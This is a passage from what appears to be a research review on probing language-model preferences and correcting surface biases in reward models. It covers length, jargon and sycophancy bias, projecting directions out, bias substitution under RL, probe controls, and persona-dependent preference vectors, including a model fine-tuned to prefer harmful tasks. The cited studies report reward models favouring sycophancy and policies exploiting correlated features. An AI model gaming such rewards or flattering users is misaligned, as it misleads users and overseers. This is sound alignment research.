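| Quality alone | 69% | 69% | 69% |

The mean difference is close to a length detector, and using a better probe does not remove the influence of length. The best linear probe corrects for how strongly the model stores length, but it still uses length because length helps predict the label. This is why the probe predicts the label better than quality alone does, 72% to 69%.

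### Surface features in preference data and reward models

The length imbalance in real data is mild. A 2024 study by Prasann Singhal and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that the longer response was chosen 56–63% of the time across open preference datasets. Training reward models on such data produced a strong correlation between length and reward.

A correlation between length and reward doesn't show that length causes the higher reward, since longer responses may also be better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, keeps the side effects of rewriting roughly equal on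 both sides.

The study used 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair. It tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork dataset, and three general models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

The reward models favored the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority did so in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The general models favored the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

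Structure was the exception because people mostly agreed with the models, which chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time. Annotators had also favored structure in the training data, choosing the list 65.5% of the time when only one response in a pair was a list.

The human verdicts on length are noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote, so three raters picking at random between two options would average 75%. Their raters averaged 71.9% on length, though they could also declare a tie, which lowers the figure somewhat. With agreement this low, it is hard to say that a reward model got any particular length pair wrong. The gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is more reliable, because random voting would have pushed the human figure towards 50%.

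### Projecting a bias out of a reward model

If a reward model stores an unwanted feature along one direction, deleting that direction should remove the bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five reward models: three recent Skywork models, a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model built on DeBERTa. For length, the null-space correction works as follows:

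1. Build pairs that differ mainly in the unwanted feature. Fein and colleagues took correct answers to school math problems and had a language model rewrite them at greater length, from about 171 words to 477.
2. Record the reward model's last-layer activation at the final token, just before the reward head.
3. Subtract the average activation of the concise answers from that of the verbose ones, and scale the result to length one. Call this direction $p$.
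4. For any new response, delete the activation's component along $p$:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

5. Pass the result to the unchanged reward head.

If the reward head is a single weight vector $w$, the correction subtracts $(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$ from the reward, so it has no effect when $w$ is orthogonal to $p$. It also removes anything else that lies along $p$, such as the extra explanation in verbose answers.

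To test the correction, Fein and colleagues measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The DeBERTa model did so 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. After the correction, the figures were 45.8% and 46.6%, so its above-chance accuracy had come entirely from length. The Allen model had the opposite problem, with 81.2% accuracy when the correct answer was concise but only 56.2% when it was verbose, probably because its developers had trained it on data selected to discourage verbosity. The correction raised its accuracy with verbose correct answers to 75.5% and left its accuracy with concise ones almost unchanged.

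Fein and colleagues also tested for biases involving uncertainty (a penalty for phrases like "I'm not entirely sure"), the position of the correct answer in a list, agreement with the user, and the writing styles of particular language models. They call the length, uncertainty and position biases low-complexity, and the other two high-complexity. As evidence, they trained a classifier to detect each feature from the activations, deleted the classifier's direction from the activations, and trained a second classifier on what remained. The table gives the range of AUCs over the five models.

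| Feature | First classifier | After deleting one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with the user | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Uncertainty is the feature most clearly captured by a single direction. In the smallest Skywork model, capturing length took more than one direction, since a second classifier still reached 0.77.

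The case for calling style and agreement complex is weaker. For style, the AUC fell to about 0.53 in four of the five models, much as it did for position. For agreement, the classifier had to distinguish agreeing with a wrong user from agreeing with a right one. Its failure suggests that both kinds of agreement share a direction, which is also how Fein and colleagues interpret it. Agreement may well be linear, but deleting its direction removes good and bad agreement together. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the correction cut the Allen model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%, and with right ones from 82.6% to 37.2%.

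### The length correction on RewardBench 2

Fein and colleagues then applied the direction they had found on math problems to *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark with many kinds of prompts. The rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for the DeBERTa model. It rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for the Allen model and by 0.009 to 0.038 for the three Skywork models.

If the correction was meant to make reward independent of length, it failed to transfer to the newer models. Fein and colleagues instead see the higher scores for long responses as consistent with a successful correction because, in their view, the newer models had been penalizing verbosity too much.

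The evidence for Fein and colleagues' reading is mixed. A correlation over a whole benchmark mixes the effect of length with differences between prompts, because some prompts call for longer answers. When they compared 64 responses to the same prompt, the Allen model's average correlation with length was slightly negative (−0.061), which supports their reading. But undoing a harmful penalty should also improve accuracy, and the Allen model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. That drop is within the five-point margin they had set for "no worse".

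The source of the pairs also matters. For the test with 64 responses per prompt on open-ended requests, Fein and colleagues built new length directions from pairs for similar requests instead of reusing the direction from math. The average size of the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. This shows that the method works on new prompts of a familiar kind, a weaker result than finding one length direction that works everywhere.

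### Reward bias substitution

Even a correction that removes length bias completely can make another bias worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what happens when developers correct a reward for one feature and then train a language model against the corrected reward. Surface features are correlated, so a model that can no longer raise its reward through length may raise it through a related feature.

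For example, suppose a reward gives one point per standard deviation of length and one per standard deviation of confidence, and that the two have a correlation of −0.5 in the model's ordinary responses because hedging takes up words. The standard training objective rewards high scores but penalizes drifting from the original model. If both features are normally distributed, each shifts in proportion to its own points plus the correlation times the other feature's points. Length and confidence therefore both rise by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the developers remove the point for length, length instead falls by 0.5 relative to the original model, and confidence rises by 1. Confidence rises twice as much for the same reward because training no longer favors longer responses, which tend to be less confident.

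Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model, with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, and four runs of each. Going from no penalty to the strong one had these effects:

- Average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended.
- The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and it became a poorer guide to whether the answer was correct (AUC down from 0.72 to 0.65).
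- Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.
- Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and neither did sycophancy.

Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less certain that it did so by raising confidence. A model trained to be brief might also lose accuracy because it writes out less relevant information before answering.

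Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of benchmark responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifted the bias or went too far, even if the benchmark includes the true reward of every response. They construct four starting models that give identical benchmark results for the same correction but end training with four different outcomes. Telling these outcomes apart requires measuring several features in responses from the trained models. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution.

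When researchers delete a length direction and fit a new probe, the new probe can use lists instead if long responses also contain more of them. It is therefore worth checking the new direction against formatting and confidence as well as length.

### Probing chosen-minus-rejected activations

Several studies look for preferences by fitting a probe to the activation of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used such probes to compare six methods of training language models on preferences: PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with each method on the UltraFeedback dataset and took activations at the final token.

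Sinha and colleagues found that KTO and GRPO made chosen and rejected responses easier to separate with a linear probe, while PPO and SimPO left separability about the same. DPO and ORPO reduced it in the Llama and Qwen models. The researchers conclude that the methods reshape the model's representation of preferences in different ways.

They describe no control for length in their methods, results or limitations. They did make the dataset symmetric by including every difference twice, once unchanged with label 1 and once with its sign reversed and label 0. This stops the probe from relying on the overall size of the activations, but it can still rely on length. If the chosen response is longer, the first copy has a positive length difference and the second a negative one, so length predicts both labels equally well.

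Final-token activations can carry information about whether an answer is verbose or concise. Fein and colleagues' classifiers used them to tell the two apart with AUCs of 0.84 to 1.00, although the activations came from reward models.

All the trained models saw the same pairs, so the differences between methods are real differences in the models' activations. But KTO may have strengthened the model's representation of quality, of length, or of both, and we can't determine which from the separability scores. ORPO's result may also reflect damage to much more than preferences, since the Llama model's average score on a general conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after ORPO training.

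### Four checks for length

The easiest check is a length-only baseline, the accuracy from always picking the longer response. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, report that the chosen response was longer in 58% of their test pairs. Their ordinary reward models scored 70.1% (built on Qwen2.5-7B) and 66.4% (built on Gemma2-9B). These scores are about 20 and 16 points above chance, but only about 12 and 8 points above the length-only baseline.

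The length baseline should allow for a curve, because a straight line would understate what length can predict. In Zhao and colleagues' data, reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened out or fell slightly.

If the probe beats the baseline, the next step is to test it on pairs of nearly equal length. Accuracy above chance on these pairs shows that the direction contains something other than length, but not how much. In the worked example at the start of this section, the mean-difference direction gets 69% of exactly matched pairs right, the same as quality alone, because only quality is left to vary. But it still gets 93% of the pairs in which the preferred response is shorter wrong.

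This reliance on length shows up in pairs where the shorter response wins, because favoring the longer response gives the wrong answer there. Zhao and colleagues' Qwen-based model was 80.7% accurate when the chosen response was the longer one and 56.9% accurate when it was the shorter one, a pattern much like that of the best linear probe in the example. Their Gemma-based model was 80.9% and 47.6% accurate, so it did worse than chance when the shorter response was chosen.

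This gap is much smaller for some reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) splits RewardBench the same way and reports accuracies of 95.1% and 77.9% for one 2024 reward model, but 96.7% and 95.7% for a larger one with 70 billion parameters. A gap also does not prove that the model relies on length. If annotators sometimes favor long responses carelessly, the pairs in which they chose the shorter response may differ from the others in other ways, such as how much the two responses differ in quality. Edited pairs, like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, avoid this problem.

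The last check, regressing length out, depends on the most assumptions. For each coordinate of the activations, a researcher fits a line that predicts the chosen-minus-rejected difference from the difference in length. The slopes capture the effect of length, and the intercepts form a vector that estimates how chosen and rejected responses differ when their lengths are equal. In the worked example, this vector is exactly the quality part, $0.5u$. Keeping the residuals instead would be a mistake because they average to zero, which removes the preference along with the effect of length.

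Regression can easily overcorrect for length when researchers apply it to rewards. Shinoda and colleagues tested a published method that estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the estimate. On RM-Bench, it raised one model's accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% when the correct answer did. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, because the method had replaced a bias towards elaborate responses with a bias against them.

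Their own method takes the neurons in a reward model that correlate most with surface features, fewer than 2% of the total, and replaces their activations with typical values. It avoids this trade-off, but partly because it changes so little. For the same model, it improved accuracy on RewardBench by about 0.1 points both when the longer response was preferred and when the shorter one was.

### When length is part of what people want

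People often prefer a longer response because it explains more, and sometimes they ask for one, but all of these corrections treat length as a nuisance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and question whether the correlation between length and preference should be zero. If it should not, removing the effect of length discards part of the preference the researcher set out to measure.

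How much information about detail is lost by controlling for length depends on what makes responses longer. Suppose length is the sum of useful detail and padding, which are independent and have equal variance. Regressing length out of detail leaves (detail − padding)/2, which has half the variance of detail. Adding one unit of detail and one unit of padding to a response leaves this value unchanged, so the added detail isn't counted.

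Much of the length effect in reward models appears to be unwanted. When Bharadwaj and colleagues told a model to lengthen responses and change nothing else, people preferred the longer version only about a third of the time. Zhao and colleagues' correction improved results even by a measure that did not adjust for length. They had a reward model pick the best of eight responses, and GPT-4 compared each pick with a fixed reference. The correction raised the win rate from 73.8% to 76.4%, and the length-adjusted win rate from 68.3% to 72.6%.

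Other corrections did remove something that people or judges wanted. Shinoda and colleagues tried a plain length penalty in a reward model that labelled training data for Llama-3-8B. The trained model's responses became 28% shorter. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, but its unadjusted win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. This is an improvement if the judge's preference for longer responses is a bias, but not if that preference is reasonable. For list structure, Bharadwaj and colleagues had human judgments to compare against. When they trained their reward models to favor lists less, the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although with so few pairs the increase could be due to chance.

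It is best to report results for a preference direction both with and without a correction for length, because the uncorrected direction counts everything correlated with length as preference and the corrected one counts none of it. If both predict choices about equally well on pairs matched for length and on pairs where the shorter response wins, whether to correct for length hardly matters. If they differ, edited pairs can show why. Some edits should add padding to the same information, and others should add detail at the same length.

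Directions can also be removed partially. Fein and colleagues tested this on a Skywork model whose scores already linked stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") to correctness fairly well, with a correlation of 0.350. Deleting the confidence directions completely reduced the correlation to 0.129, but subtracting only half of each component left it nearly unchanged at 0.353.

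## Judging a probe's accuracy against controls

A length-only baseline is one kind of control, a comparison that shows how much of a probe's accuracy can be explained without a preference. A probe that predicts 80% of choices may have found a preference that the model computes, but it may instead have memorized its training examples, used the topic, or combined pieces of information that the model itself keeps separate.

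### Why a perfect fit in training means little

Suppose a researcher has 3,000 preference pairs from a model whose activations each contain 4,096 numbers. For each pair, the probe receives the difference between the two responses' activations and should output a positive number if the first response is preferred. The probe has 4,096 adjustable weights and only 3,000 pairs to fit.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labellings such a probe can fit. Take $N$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, in general position (no $d$ or fewer of them are linearly dependent). Of the $2^N$ ways to label them positive or negative, a linear probe can fit exactly

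$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

In two dimensions, the formula gives all 4 labellings of two vectors, 6 of the 8 labellings of three vectors, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. Whenever $N$ is no larger than $d$, it gives $2^N$, which is every labelling. With 3,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on the real labels, on the same labels reversed, or on labels assigned by coin flip.

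The share of labellings the probe can fit drops to one half at 8,192 vectors, twice the number of dimensions, and to less than one in a million billion at 9,000. Some studies include every difference a second time with its sign and label reversed. These copies don't count toward the totals, because a probe that gets one copy right automatically gets the other right too.

Researchers therefore test probes on held-out data. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin flip will score about 50% on new pairs, however well it fitted the old ones. But a random split only keeps memorization from raising the score when what the probe memorized is useless outside the training set, and it leaves two other problems unsolved.

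If the data is split by pair, the same task can appear in both training and test pairs. A probe that has memorized that one task is popular will then get new pairs containing it right. Splitting by task prevents this overlap.

The other is a confound that the training and test data share. Suppose a model likes math and dislikes harmful requests, and 60% of the variance in its utilities lies between topics. A probe that reads only the topic will correlate with the utilities at √0.6, about 0.77, on any random split. More test data won't reveal the problem, because the new tasks come from the same topics. Holding out a whole topic will, because the probe wasn't trained on that topic's utilities and can't rank the tasks within it.

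### Control tasks and selectivity

Some memorization carries over to held-out data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure it. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from its activation in ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition.

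ELMo can't have learned the control task's tags, because they are assigned to words at random. To predict them, a probe has to recognize each word and remember its tag. The probe can do this on new sentences too, because most of their words also appeared in its training data. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
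|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The top two probes perform about equally well on the real task. However, the one with a hidden layer can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

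The lower two rows show the effect of a rank limit. A linear probe for 45 tags has a weight matrix with 45 rows. Hewitt and Liang replaced this matrix with the product of two thinner ones, so the probe first projects the activation onto 10 directions and then computes all 45 scores from those 10 numbers. Real accuracy fell by 0.2 points and control accuracy by 7.2. Shrinking the other probe's hidden layer to 10 units had a similar effect. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some of a probe's inputs during training, was the usual way to limit probes at the time, but it barely changed the selectivity of the probes with hidden layers on this task.

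A rank limit can't constrain a typical preference probe, because the probe outputs a single number and so already has rank one. Cover's formula describes this kind of probe, whose capacity comes from its thousands of weights. The remaining options are more data, fewer input dimensions or a penalty on large weights.

Control tasks are also harder to design for preferences. Belinkov (2021) points out in the review *Probing Classifiers* that they suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. A preference label belongs to a whole response, and most responses occur only once, so a probe trained on a random label for each response would learn nothing it could apply to the test set. Researchers would have to assign the random labels to something that recurs. They could, for instance, give each topic a random score and train a probe to predict it.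 High accuracy on new tasks would show how easily the probe can exploit the topic, but not how much it does so when trained on real utilities.

### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe could learn them. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) questioned whether accuracy on these tasks depends only on the probe. If it does, accuracy should stay the same when the activations change. They tested this by comparing GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, with a copy whose weights they had randomly reset.

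| Method | Trained GPT-2: real task | Trained GPT-2: control | Random GPT-2: real task | Random GPT-2: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods, by 13 points for the linear probe and 24 points for the probe with a hidden layer. A trained network evidently makes words easier to identify, which makes random tags easier to memorize.

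For the prompting method, Li and colleagues trained a sequence of vectors that they placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag, without a separate classifier. This method has the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But it ranks first by the random-network control, because its score there is about the same as always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns the least on its own.

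Hewitt and Liang's own results show the same dependence. With the same kind of linear probe, control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Part-of-speech accuracy was also higher on the first layer, at 97.2% against 96.6%. Given the difference in control accuracy, Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because words are easier to identify in the first layer, not because it represents parts of speech better.

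Hewitt and Liang also tried an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings. It had the highest control accuracy of the three, 75.7%, so resetting weights had the opposite effect to the one in GPT-2. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang kept the trained word embeddings, which identify words well, while Li and colleagues reset everything. The untrained network also reached 96.3% on the real task. Selectivity is therefore a fair way to compare two probes on the same activations, but between layers or models it depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the activations reveal the word.

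### Probes that are too flexible or too restricted

Controls of this kind mostly guard against a probe that learns the task itself instead of decoding what the model already represents. The opposite error is using a probe too simple to find structure that is there. A small example shows both errors.

Suppose one coordinate of each response's activation records whether the prompt calls for warmth (+1) or precision (−1), and another records which of the two the response offers, coded the same way. People prefer the response that offers what the prompt calls for, so the score should be the product of the two coordinates. Each pair contains one warm and one precise response to the same prompt. Half the prompts call for warmth and half for precision.

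As with the earlier tax questions and condolence notes, a linear probe has to favor one kind of response everywhere, so it gets 50% of pairs right. A probe with a hidden layer can get 100% by learning to multiply the two coordinates. The probe does this multiplication itself, so its accuracy does not show that the model combines the coordinates or represents the preference. The linear probe's 50% does not show that the model lacks the preference either, because the model may combine the coordinates in a later layer.

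Subtracting one response's activations from the other's before fitting the probe cancels the coordinate for what the prompt calls for, because both responses have the same value there. Even the flexible probe then drops to 50%. A study that uses only these differences can therefore miss prompt-dependent preferences, whichever probe it uses.

Hewitt and Liang describe a probe that was probably too flexible. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", this probe, which had a hidden layer, often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun when the correct label was singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They attribute the mistake to the flexible probe finding separate signs of "ends in -s" and "proper noun" and combining them itself.

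A harder task is predicting which word each word depends on grammatically. On this task, a simple bilinear probe, which multiplies two activations together through a weight matrix, scored 89.0%, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simple probe can't extract some information about sentence structure. But the control accuracies were 82.4% and 92.0%, respectively, so some of the second probe's extra accuracy may be memorization.

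Researchers disagree about which error matters more. As Belinkov recounts, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. But the original text contains at least as much information as any activation computed from it, so no layer could score higher than the raw text by this standard. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy, as well as the accuracy itself. They count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, and this number is higher when the probe needs a complicated rule or many examples. Pimentel and colleagues later recommended reporting accuracy for probes of several levels of complexity. For preferences, that would mean reporting results for both a linear probe and a more complex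 one, with the same controls for each.

### A preference vector for 6,000 tasks

The preference-vector study by Gilg and colleagues applies more of these controls than most work on preferences does. The researchers showed a model two tasks at a time, in random order, and let it choose which to complete. They then fitted a utility for each task from these choices. The pool of 6,000 tasks came from five sources: real user queries, generic instructions, competition math problems, harmful requests, and prompts designed to make values conflict.

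They then gave the model each task on its own and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt. The activation therefore can't contain a comparison with another task or the result of a choice between two. Their probe is a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, fitted by ridge regression, which minimizes

$$\sum_i (u_i - w\cdot x_i - b)^2 + \alpha\,|w|^2$$

where $u_i$ is a task's utility and $x_i$ its activation. The last term penalizes large weights. It matters here because Gemma-3-27B's activations have 5,376 dimensions and the probe had only 4,000 training tasks. Without the penalty, it could almost certainly have matched every training utility exactly, for the same reason that a linear probe can fit any labels in Cover's result.

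Gilg and colleagues used another 1,000 tasks to choose the penalty α and kept the last 1,000 for testing. They took the test utilities from a separate round of choices. Varying α about twentyfold made little difference, as the correlation on the tuning tasks stayed between 0.862 and 0.870.

To check for topic effects, they sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained a probe on 13 and used it to predict the utilities of tasks in the one left out. They repeated this for every topic.

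| Correlation with utilities | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks, familiar topics | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| New tasks, unseen topic | 0.834 | 0.872 |

A probe that had only learned which topics the model likes would have done far worse on unseen topics. Topic still matters somewhat, and more for Qwen, because the share of variance explained (the squared correlation) falls on unseen topics from 75% to 70% for Gemma and from 89% to 76% for Qwen.

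Noise in the utilities accounts for only a little of the variance the probe leaves unexplained. Gilg's earlier report on Gemma, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, measured the utilities several times and found a correlation of 0.94 with the original run. If the noise is similar in the later study, even a probe that predicted the true utilities perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.97. Gemma's 0.867 then corresponds to roughly 80% of the variance that repeats from one run to the next. That is a lot for a single direction, but it leaves a fifth of the repeatable variance unexplained.

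### What a text encoder can predict

Even on an unseen topic, a probe might predict utilities from features of the task rather than from the model's evaluation of it. A physics problem resembles a math problem, so a probe trained on any representation that captures the resemblance will predict similar utilities for both. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder (a separate model that turns a text into a vector reflecting its content). The probes on both language models were more accurate than this one, by a wider margin on unseen topics than on familiar ones.

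How impressive the probe's accuracy is depends on the strength of the encoder it is compared with. In the earlier report, an encoder with only 22 million parameters reached a correlation of 0.35 on unseen topics, while the probe on Gemma reached 0.82. A reader objected that such a small encoder was an unfair baseline. Gilg agreed and tried the 8-billion-parameter encoder, which came close to the 0.63 that a probe reached on Gemma's pre-trained version (before Google trained it to follow instructions). The larger encoder roughly tripled the variance that text content could explain, from 12% to nearly 40%, compared with 67% for the probe on Gemma.

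The remaining gap may show that instruction training gave the model evaluations of its own, but more mundane explanations are possible. Instruction training may simply teach a model to gather information about a task at the end of the user's turn, where the probe reads it, as Gilg acknowledges. A larger model may also represent task content better than the encoder does. The reader proposed a better test, using two models with different preferences to see whether each model's activations predict its own choices better than the other model's activations do. If the activations only describe tasks well, both sets should predict those choices equally well.

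The text encoder is a strong baseline even for separating true statements from false ones. The preference probe does this in both models, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, although its training had nothing to do with truth. Gilg and colleagues count this as generalization, but the encoder separates true from false about as well, so the result does not show that the model's own evaluation is involved.

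### The sign flip under an "evil" persona

A better way to separate content from evaluation is to keep the task fixed and change what the model prefers. Gilg and colleagues did this with a persona prompt describing a character who enjoys cruelty and despises constructive work. They took 500 harmful tasks, had a language model rewrite each as a harmless task on the same topic, and supplied a response that fulfilled the request. They read the probe at the end of that response, with and without the persona prompt. Without a persona prompt, the model plays its default role, which they call the Assistant.

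| Average score of harmful tasks minus harmless ones | Assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference probe on Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 | +5.67 |
| Text-encoder probe | −3.23 | −1.01 | +2.22 |

The tasks and responses are the same in both columns, so the score of a probe that read only those would not have changed. The preference probe's score reversed, while the text encoder's did not. Another persona prompt for a character who claims to have an inner life but does not enjoy cruelty reduced the gap on Gemma without reversing it.

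However, the gaps for both probes shifted, and they differ only in how much. The text encoder also processes the persona prompt, and its gap shrank by 69%, while the preference probe's gap changed by 125% of its original size. A reader who saw only the signs of the gaps might miss that both had shifted.

The reversal also does not hold across both models and both positions in the text. On Gemma, it appears at the end of the supplied response, but at the end of the user's request the gap only shrinks. On Qwen, the gap only shrinks at both positions. A prompt telling the model to lie reversed the preference probe's ordering of true and false statements on Gemma, but the same kind of instruction also reversed the text encoder's ordering.

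Smaller changes in preference give more consistent results. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" and compared the change in the probe's score with the change in how often the model chose a task. For tasks about the subject of the instruction, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. When the tasks mixed a liked subject with a disliked activity, such as a math problem about cheese, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.88 in two designs. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the person disliked a subject instead of being fascinated by it. The task matching that subject had the largest score shift of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

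Both versions of the biography mention the subject, so the probe is detecting more than the mention. It might still be detecting that the prompt describes the subject favorably. The one altered sentence states the preference in plain words, so a good text encoder could pick it up, although Gilg and colleagues argue that a descriptive probe should not. Running the encoder on the same biographies would be an easy way to test this.

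### Does the probe work for other personas?

Gilg and colleagues next tested whether a probe trained on the Assistant's preferences could predict those of six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. They applied the probe to activations recorded under each persona's prompt and used the correlation between the Assistant's utilities and the persona's as a baseline. The probe beat this baseline for every persona. The evil character's utilities correlate at −0.146 with the Assistant's but at +0.243 with the probe's scores. When they trained a probe on each persona and tested it on the others, it beat the corresponding baseline in all 42 combinations.

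They reason that a probe that only predicted the Assistant's utilities could not do better than the utilities themselves. That holds if the probe's errors are random, but errors can happen to match another persona's preferences. Suppose the probe ignored the persona prompt completely and its scores still correlated at 0.867 with the Assistant's utilities. Their correlation with the evil persona's utilities could then mathematically be anything from −0.62 to +0.37. To reach +0.243, the part of the scores unrelated to the Assistant's utilities would need a correlation of 0.75 with the corresponding part of the evil persona's utilities, which seems unlikely. The probe's scores for the same tasks without any persona prompt would be a tighter baseline and would settle the matter.

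The result for this character is not very stable either. The earlier report tested a sadist with the same name and a very similar description, and the correlation was −0.16. That test used different tasks, a neighboring layer and a different token.

Even where a probe transfers to another persona, it stays strongly biased toward the persona it was trained on. Averaged over pairs of personas other than the Assistant, a probe's scores with another persona active had a correlation of 0.43 with that persona's utilities, but 0.674 with those of the persona it was trained on. The seven probes' weight vectors have an average cosine of only 0.09. Gilg and colleagues caution that different weights can read the same information, which is true when activations are correlated across dimensions. Still, these results suggest that personas partly share preference information, and they are hard to reconcile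 with one direction that serves every persona.

Probes failed most clearly to transfer between personas when one persona was trained into the weights. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples until it behaved like a sadist and picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs. The Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the Assistant's. On their own personas' utilities, the two probes correlated at 0.94 and 0.71, respectively.

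Gilg and colleagues compare these near-zero values with the 0.4 to 0.7 typical of prompted personas. By the rule they use elsewhere, the baseline should be the correlation between the two sets of utilities. That correlation is probably negative, because the fine-tuned model ranks harmful requests near the top and math at the bottom. So −0.10 might not be worse than the baseline, but the probe is still useless for predicting what the fine-tuned model will choose.

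Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. On the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the standard model beat the utility baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters tested. One character, trained to give subtly harmful advice, had utilities that correlated with the standard model's at −0.14, while the probe reached 0.25. The probe figures use the best of five layers for each character, so they are slightly inflated. Gilg and colleagues suggest that small models may represent different personas' preferences in a shared space, while large models have the capacity to represent them separately. This is still a guess, because the evidence from large models covers only one fine-tuned persona on one model.

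### Explanations that survive the controls

Neither memorization nor a list of favored topics can explain the preference vector. Fixed features of the task text explain a good part of its accuracy, but not how its scores change with the prompt on Gemma. Two other readings fit most of the results. The direction may track how favorably the whole conversation, including any persona prompt, presents a task. Or it may track how willing the model is to go along with the request, much like the inclination to agree that may underlie the Valence-Assent Axis. Willingness may be close to what people mean by a preference in a language model, so the second reading describes preference more narrowly rather than ruling it out. But willingness would poorly describe how the model ranks two harmless tasks when it would readily complete both.

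None of these controls can show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov describes an experiment by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which some property of the sentences never varied. The property was useless for the models' task, yet probes could sometimes still predict it from the activations. Testing whether a direction matters to the model's choices requires interventions, and Gilg and colleagues' steering and removal experiments support different conclusions about this.

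The controls also can't show that the direction is the only one. Gilg and colleagues found that other directions predict utilities nearly as well on familiar topics, and they claim only that a preference vector exists.

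## How the fitting method fixes the number of dimensions

Gilg and colleagues are right to claim only that a preference vector exists. Their linear probe outputs one number, so it would return one direction whether the model uses one or fifty. Several other common methods have a similar limit.

| Method | Most directions it can return |
|---|---|
| Difference between two groups' average activations | 1 |
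| Linear probe for one number, such as a utility | 1 |
| Linear classifier with K classes | K − 1 |
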